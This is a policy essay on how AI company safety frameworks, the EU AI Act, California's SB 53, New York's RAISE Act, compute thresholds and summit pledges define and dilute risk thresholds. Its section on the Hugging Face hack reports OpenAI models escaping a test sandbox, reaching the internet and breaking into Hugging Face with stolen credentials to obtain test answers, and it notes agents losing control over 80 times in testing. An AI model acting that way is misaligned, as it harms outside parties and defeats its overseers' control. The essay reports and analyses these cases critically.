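All three companies have revised their policies, and they often disagree with critics about whether a revision clarified a promise or weakened it. One simple test is to apply the old and new versions to the same hypothetical models. The revision clarified the promise if both versions impose the same duties for every model, and weakened it if the new version removes or reduces a duty for any of them.

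| Change | Company's stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces tests specified in advance with an "affirmative case" (October 2024) | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious | Mixed: the company has to show safety, but there is no fixed trigger |
| Anthropic allows up to six months of improvements between full assessments, not three (October 2024) | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them | Weaker, though the tests may be better |
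| Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level (March 2025) | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Weaker |
| OpenAI drops persuasion as a category (April 2025) | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | Narrower |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security (May 2025) | The threats in question do not depend on them | Weaker |
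| Google DeepMind rewrites its critical capability levels (September 2025) | To identify the threats that need the strictest treatment | Presented as a clarification |
| Anthropic makes its strictest safeguards recommendations for the whole industry (February 2026) | One company cannot control the total risk | Dilution |
| Anthropic's trust gains the power to demand outside reviews (April 2026) | None in the changelog | Stronger |

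OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework is a clear case of narrowing. The first version set a "critical" threshold for a model persuasive enough to convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. The second version dropped this threshold, so a model with that ability would no longer trigger anything under the framework. The blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reason "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and accepted only that society has to provide some of the answer.

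A revision can make a threshold both clearer and higher. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state's weapons development. The current threshold for novel weapons applies when a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to its footnotes, the experts number in the hundreds worldwide, the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and the comparison is with a world that has only the AI of 2023. This is much easier to apply than "substantially". But a model that only doubled the speed of an existing state programme might have met the older threshold and would not meet the current one, because the programme would still need its experts.

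Google DeepMind's changes look more like clarification, and some raised its standards. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that version 3.0 would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The company later extended the post to cover version 3.1, which added a further set of "tracked" capability levels in some domains and a tougher security standard. Under both versions, the company still decides which risks are acceptable.

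The largest change was Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It listed the strictest safeguards among the measures for the industry, and Anthropic added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

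When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it had spent more than two years learning about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the new policy, it attributes the change to the collective action problem behind the competitor clauses, and adds that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Outsiders might also reasonably have doubted that a company would keep the old promise and stop while its competitors overtook it.

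The rewrite also added requirements for Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on these goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". If it misses one, it has to explain why in a risk report, but it does not have to hold back a model.

This change was a dilution by the test of imaginary models. The 2025 text would have required Anthropic to stop if it could not make a model acceptably safe, and the current text might not. The change may still be sensible, as Anthropic argues, but the original promise mattered most in the situation that the company now treats as an exception. Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything had tested it. The promise that companies made in Seoul to hold back a model that cannot be made acceptably safe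 has no exception for competitors.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Since 2024 Anthropic has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because rapid progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. It split the threshold in two in March 2025 and revised its definition in April and July 2026. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current in early December.

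A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help
- it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling
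- the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress

The factor of two is unusually exact for a safety policy. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms make training effectively 9 times larger in a normal year. At double that rate, two years of growth would happen in one, making training effectively 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

The quantity a threshold measures matters as much as the number it sets. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers might need to work roughly ten times faster for overall progress to double, since progress also depends on computing power and good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. A twofold threshold would have been very low for researchers' speed, but it is high for overall progress, which the policy measures.

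Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be but other things slowed down by the same amount, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold was meant to catch the start of a runaway process. The exclusion fits that purpose, but it also means that AI could do a great deal of the research without meeting the threshold. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that the next risk report assessed.

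Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, the gap between 1.97 and two is the difference between growth of about 76 times and 81 times, which no existing test could detect with any confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

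Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks that autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic already had. On 9 November the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

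The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration that it expects. This is sensible because expectations give earlier warning than benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. The company admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened.

It is also harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner reports that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

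The policy does attach duties to the threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and undertake ambitious security projects. The policy includes security strong enough to stop "top-tier states" only as a recommendation for the industry. It requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has concluded that the threshold has been met, but not by its newest released model, so on a literal reading the review requirement may not apply yet.

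## Undefined terms in laws and government agreements on frontier AI

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated AI research, decided for itself when it had met that threshold, and can revise it with its board's approval. A company has less freedom over a term in a law. Europe, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI since 2024, and governments have also made less binding commitments about the same dangers. The table lists the main laws and commitments, starting with the most binding.

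| Rule or pledge | Force | Open term | Definition | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Acceptable" systemic risk | Levels that each company sets in advance | The company first, then the European Commission and EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The company first, then the attorney general and state courts |
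| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | "Catastrophic risk" | Close to California's | The company first, then state officials and courts |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | "Covered frontier models" | Unpublished | The federal government |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet clear |
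| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Political promise | "Severe" risk | None | Each government |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Human control of AI | None yet | Nobody yet |

### "Acceptable" risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because many people use the model or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It gives no figure for "significant". Companies must test these models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

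The duties came into force on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the European Commission could begin fining companies a year later, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code explains how to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure for judging whether a risk is acceptable:

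1. The company identifies its model's systemic risks. It always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk it sets measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept.
3. It tests the model and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds all the risks acceptable.

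Suppose a company decides that a model is unacceptable without more safeguards if it succeeds in half of a set of simulated break-ins, and allows a margin of 10 percentage points. A model that succeeds in 43 per cent falls within the margin, so the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back, but the company itself chose the break-ins, the threshold and the margin.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies decide how much risk to accept, but considers it critical that they decide in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. Deciding in advance should discourage changes like the one Anthropic made to its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A company that has signed the code can still revise its framework, but it must explain the change and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office.

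Three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, the code also made manipulation one of four compulsory risks, so companies that sign it can no longer decide for themselves whether to cover manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A company therefore decides first what is acceptable, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The company can challenge such an order in the EU's courts. This makes "acceptable" more like "reasonable care" in negligence law than like "context-appropriate" control in Geneva, where nobody outside a government can rule on its weapons. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so the courts have not had time to define the word much.

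### California's figure for catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, defines the law's central term, catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its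 developer or user.

This is much stricter than some companies' own definitions. California's financial figure is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of "severe" harm.

The law specifies how large a disaster must be, but not how likely it must be for the risk to count as "material". A one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 people probably doesn't qualify and a one-in-ten chance surely does, but the law sets no cutoff between them. The threshold of 50 deaths also applies to a single incident, so a model could help 30 separate attackers kill 10 people each, 300 in total, without any incident passing it.

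The phrase about cyberattacks and crimes is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". California law thus uses the word "meaningful" from the Geneva weapons talks, again without defining it. This gives a company an incentive to argue that an attack was outside this part of the law because an employee had been watching the model's activity, even if the employee had no real chance of stopping it.

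SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and applies them, and must then follow it. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times as much.

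The first public dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). The law had made OpenAI's voluntary promise a legal duty, but OpenAI was still the first to interpret that promise, and it chose an interpretation under which it had complied.

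An outside auditor might have checked that reading before the release. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold to meet opponents' concerns. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom has conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough".

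### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them and put them in an isolated environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected to the outside, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might be storing the test answers. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods.

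The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions. California's attorney general says it lasted two and a half days, which works out to an average of about one action every 13 seconds. A person could hardly have supervised it meaningfully, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to, because the company did not know about the attack.

SB 53 still did not require OpenAI to report the hack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident on the list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In FindLaw's version of the definition, this counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law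 as excluding OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception. But the company could also have argued that the hack did not "materially" increase any catastrophic risk.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different reason in December. He wrote that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. AI companies generally keep their training figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold made a difference. The requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm would have excluded most of the case anyway.

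Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the hack that he still thought the law was strong. By September he considered its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to an August report, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

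State officials turned to older and vaguer laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

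OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It also said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). None of the allegations has been tried yet.

If the case goes that far, a San Francisco court will have to consider which safeguards were adequate for testing models that can hack, much as English judges once considered whether Menlove had stacked his hay with reasonable care. The hack fell below SB 53's exact figures because it killed nobody and cost less than $1 billion. The word "adequately" could still cover it, despite being undefined, because a court has the power to apply the word.

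### New York's amended law

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The word "unreasonable" was open to interpretation, but it affected whether a company could lawfully release a model.

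Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version follows California's law closely and drops the prohibition. This dilutes the bill by the same test that applies to company frameworks, because any company that publishes a framework and follows it could now release a model that the original bill would have kept off the market. Companies reasonably argued that different rules in two large states would make compliance harder without necessarily making anyone safer.

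New York did keep some stricter features. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days, repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not been enforced yet. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and all three states' laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

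### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers also need to decide which models to regulate, and most have based this on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶.

A developer can work out the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ per second:

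10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The company would cross the EU's line in two weeks and California's in about five months. It would know this before it started, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. No capability threshold in a company framework is as exact. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, favoured compute over other measures of a model's cost but recommended combining it with other kinds of evidence.

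Compute is a weak measure because it captures what went into a model, not what the model can do. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure also covers the later stages of training.

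"Most" leaves room for a few larger models, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's SB 53, which would require it to publish a framework. But duties attached to individual models, such as reporting incidents, do not apply to the smaller ones. A company could therefore release a smaller but very capable model and have no duty under SB 53 to report incidents involving it.

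The compute threshold fails to track what models can do mainly because training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold.

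Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American compute threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish accepts that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it many of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Some dangers also have little to do with size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

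A compute threshold can also cover models that aren't especially capable. A developer may cross it by training a model inefficiently, and as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold with quite ordinary models. Lowering the threshold would cover even more of them. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by Wiener in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶.

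The two laws differ in how they handle these errors. The EU only presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. A company can try to show that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines lists with a broader test. The Commission can also change the threshold, which still captured every frontier model when the code came out, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

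California's compute threshold is part of its legal definition of a frontier model, so no official can add a model that falls below it. From 2027, the state's technology department will report every year on whether to update the threshold, but the department can only advise. If lawmakers took two years to act and training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the threshold would end up 36 times too high.

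Some researchers want to measure the model more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. "Well enough" would be another threshold term for each company to interpret. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

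Compute probably still works as a first filter that tells regulators which companies to examine, but it is a poor guide to which models are safe. This problem also affects proposals for international agreements, several of which rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters. The LessWrong post raises the concern that dangerous models may soon be within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A reply notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, in which case the threshold still covers the most important models, at least for now.

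### Federal licensing without a published standard

The US government has instead kept its threshold secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have required licences anyway, because it invoked no statute that would allow this, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

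The administration soon found another legal route. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version. Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

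Organisations that disagree on much else describe the result similarly. FAI, a think tank that generally favours innovation over regulation, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *AI+ Government* refers to a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without stating any rules.

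The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Its key term, "covered frontier models", determines which companies it affects. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) lists what was still unclear in October, including which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

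This is the reverse of self-interpretation, because the company has no say in the judgement and may not know the standard. Officials can change an unpublished standard from one model to the next, and a company that disagrees would struggle to show a court that they had applied it wrongly.

The government could keep its tests secret and still publish the level of danger it is testing for, who decides, and how to appeal. Secrecy does have some advantages. A public list of the hacking abilities that worry the government might help attackers, and companies could train a model to score just below a published threshold. Officials also need to move quickly when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

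The secrecy also makes it harder to trust the decisions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". It quotes a suspicion that the June withdrawal had less to do with the model than with the administration's long feud with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. The suspicion may be unfair, but without a published standard the administration cannot easily show that it would have treated another company's model the same way. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it had done so.

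The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, may produce some public standards. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

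The auditors may therefore start work a month before anyone has decided what they should check. At first they could only compare a company's conduct with its own policies, which is roughly what the outside firm that reviews Anthropic already does. Demanding standards would give them something independent to apply. If the standards only require "appropriate" controls, each company will presumably keep deciding what is appropriate.

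### Promises between governments

Governments came closest to a common threshold in May 2024, at the Seoul summit. Companies there promised to define intolerable risks, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds for "severe" risks from frontier AI. The examples in the ministers' statement included a model that could "meaningfully" help people make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

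The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. The French hosts had shifted the focus from safety to investment, access and the public benefits of AI, and about 60 countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

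At the New Delhi summit a year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the final declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. But the declaration was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and it set no level of danger that a model must not reach. The companies' new commitments there were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

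Russia vetoed the word "negotiate" in the weapons talks, but no government vetoed the Seoul thresholds. The host of each AI summit chooses its subject, and later hosts chose other subjects. A promise can lapse without opposition if no permanent body is responsible for carrying it out.

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, tried to revive the idea in September 2025. Their Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual debate, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that no AI should cross, with strong enforcement. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments but suggested examples, including bans on AI that copies itself without permission and on weapons that kill without "meaningful human control".

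A ban on self-copying would be fairly easy to define, since investigators could look for unauthorised copies on other computers. The weapons example takes its threshold from a negotiation that had already failed for more than a decade to define it. Governments have not agreed on any red lines of this kind, and fewer than four weeks of 2026 remain.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants international principles before a British law on AI, so for now the proposal does not bind any country, including Britain.

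Burnham's warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, so "control" has a narrower meaning here than it does for weapons, but companies could still interpret it differently. One company might have a person approve every change that an AI makes to its successor, while another might have a person read a weekly summary and keep the power to stop the work. Both could reasonably tell the G20 that humans were in control. The promised independent checks would be more useful if the compact specified which of these arrangements it requires.

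## Whether frontier AI faces the same deadlock

To sign the Manchester Compact, governments would have to agree on what human control of AI means, much as they have tried to do for weapons in Geneva. But most rules on frontier AI come from companies and legislatures, and neither works by consensus. The table compares the weapons talks with the three places where people now write rules for frontier AI.

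| | Weapons talks | Company frameworks | Domestic law | Agreements between states on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto | Any of 128 parties | Only the company's own leaders or board | In the US, a president or governor, unless legislators override them | Nobody, but any government can stay out |
| Who interprets the words | Each state | The company | The company first, then a regulator or court | Each government |
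| How fast the text can change | Over years | Within days | Over months or years | At each summit, roughly once a year |
| Whether outsiders can observe compliance | Rarely, because armies keep weapons and procedures secret | Partly, through reports that the company edits | Better, if officials use their powers to demand information | Hardly, because the promises contain little to check |
| Who gains from vagueness | Governments that have or want the weapons | A company whose model is near a threshold | Companies, and officials who want a free hand | Governments that want to sign without changing anything |
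| What happens without agreement | Armies carry on under existing law | Each company follows its own policy, or none | Older, general laws still apply | National laws and company policies still apply |

This suggests that agreements between states will tend towards deadlock, and that companies will tend to dilute their commitments and interpret them for themselves. Domestic law should avoid all three problems as long as a regulator or court can decide what the words mean. This hypothesis is roughly right, but each part has counterexamples.

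### Agreements between states

Deadlock only partly describes the Geneva talks, because the consensus rule also led to dilution. The title of law professor Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* describes the November outcome fairly, since diplomats had weakened the text until nobody objected.

No government has a veto at the AI summits, so they have not deadlocked. A government that dislikes a declaration stays out and the others sign. China signed the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, stayed out of the Seoul declaration in 2024 and signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. Neither China's absence in Seoul nor the American and British refusals in Paris stopped a declaration. A different voting rule would not have kept the ministers' Seoul promise of shared thresholds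 from lapsing, though a secretariat with a deadline might have.

Talks on a binding limit for frontier AI would be more like the weapons talks. The limit would do little good unless both the United States and China accepted it, so each would have a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule.

Companies have put the same kind of veto into their own proposals, so their commitments can end in deadlock too. One unwilling company could prevent a pause in frontier development, just as one unwilling government can prevent a protocol. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same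 time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. No company promised to go first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twenty signatories, including those that joined later, and found that twelve had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories. Those companies had published no threshold that they could dilute or interpret in their own favour.

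The most detailed study of the existing frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and two further researchers reviewed the scores. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting provisions that already exist. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check.

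Anthropic's 34 per cent is a score for the text of its framework, not for how well it kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one that wrote a longer document. Their benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. G42's framework, which SaferAI had helped write, came third. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

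The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies' conduct as well as their documents. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The best company scored 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall score, Future of Life Institute | Seoul commitments, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
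| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | Framework published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | Published, substantially implemented |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None to score | 0.88 | Signed, nothing published |
| Alibaba Cloud | None to score | 0.87 | Not signed |
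| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | Published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | None to score | 0.47 | Not signed |
| Mistral | None to score | 0.33 | Signed, nothing published |

A company's published promises are weak evidence of what it does. Google DeepMind and Meta received nearly the same score for their documents but very different scores overall. xAI published a framework but scored below two Chinese companies that had not published one.

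The institute's scores have limits too. The institute campaigns on AI risk, though outside experts did the grading. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute had to assume that official company reports were true. Descriptions of how far companies have implemented their frameworks come partly from the companies themselves.

Companies' own answers seem fairly reliable on simpler matters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to score companies on promises they made in 2023, and its findings largely agreed with those of a journalist who had relied on the companies' replies. But the journalist was checking things like whether companies watermark AI content, and it is much harder to check whether a safeguard is adequate.

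xAI's framework also provides direct evidence of dilution. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework that August no longer contained the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results.

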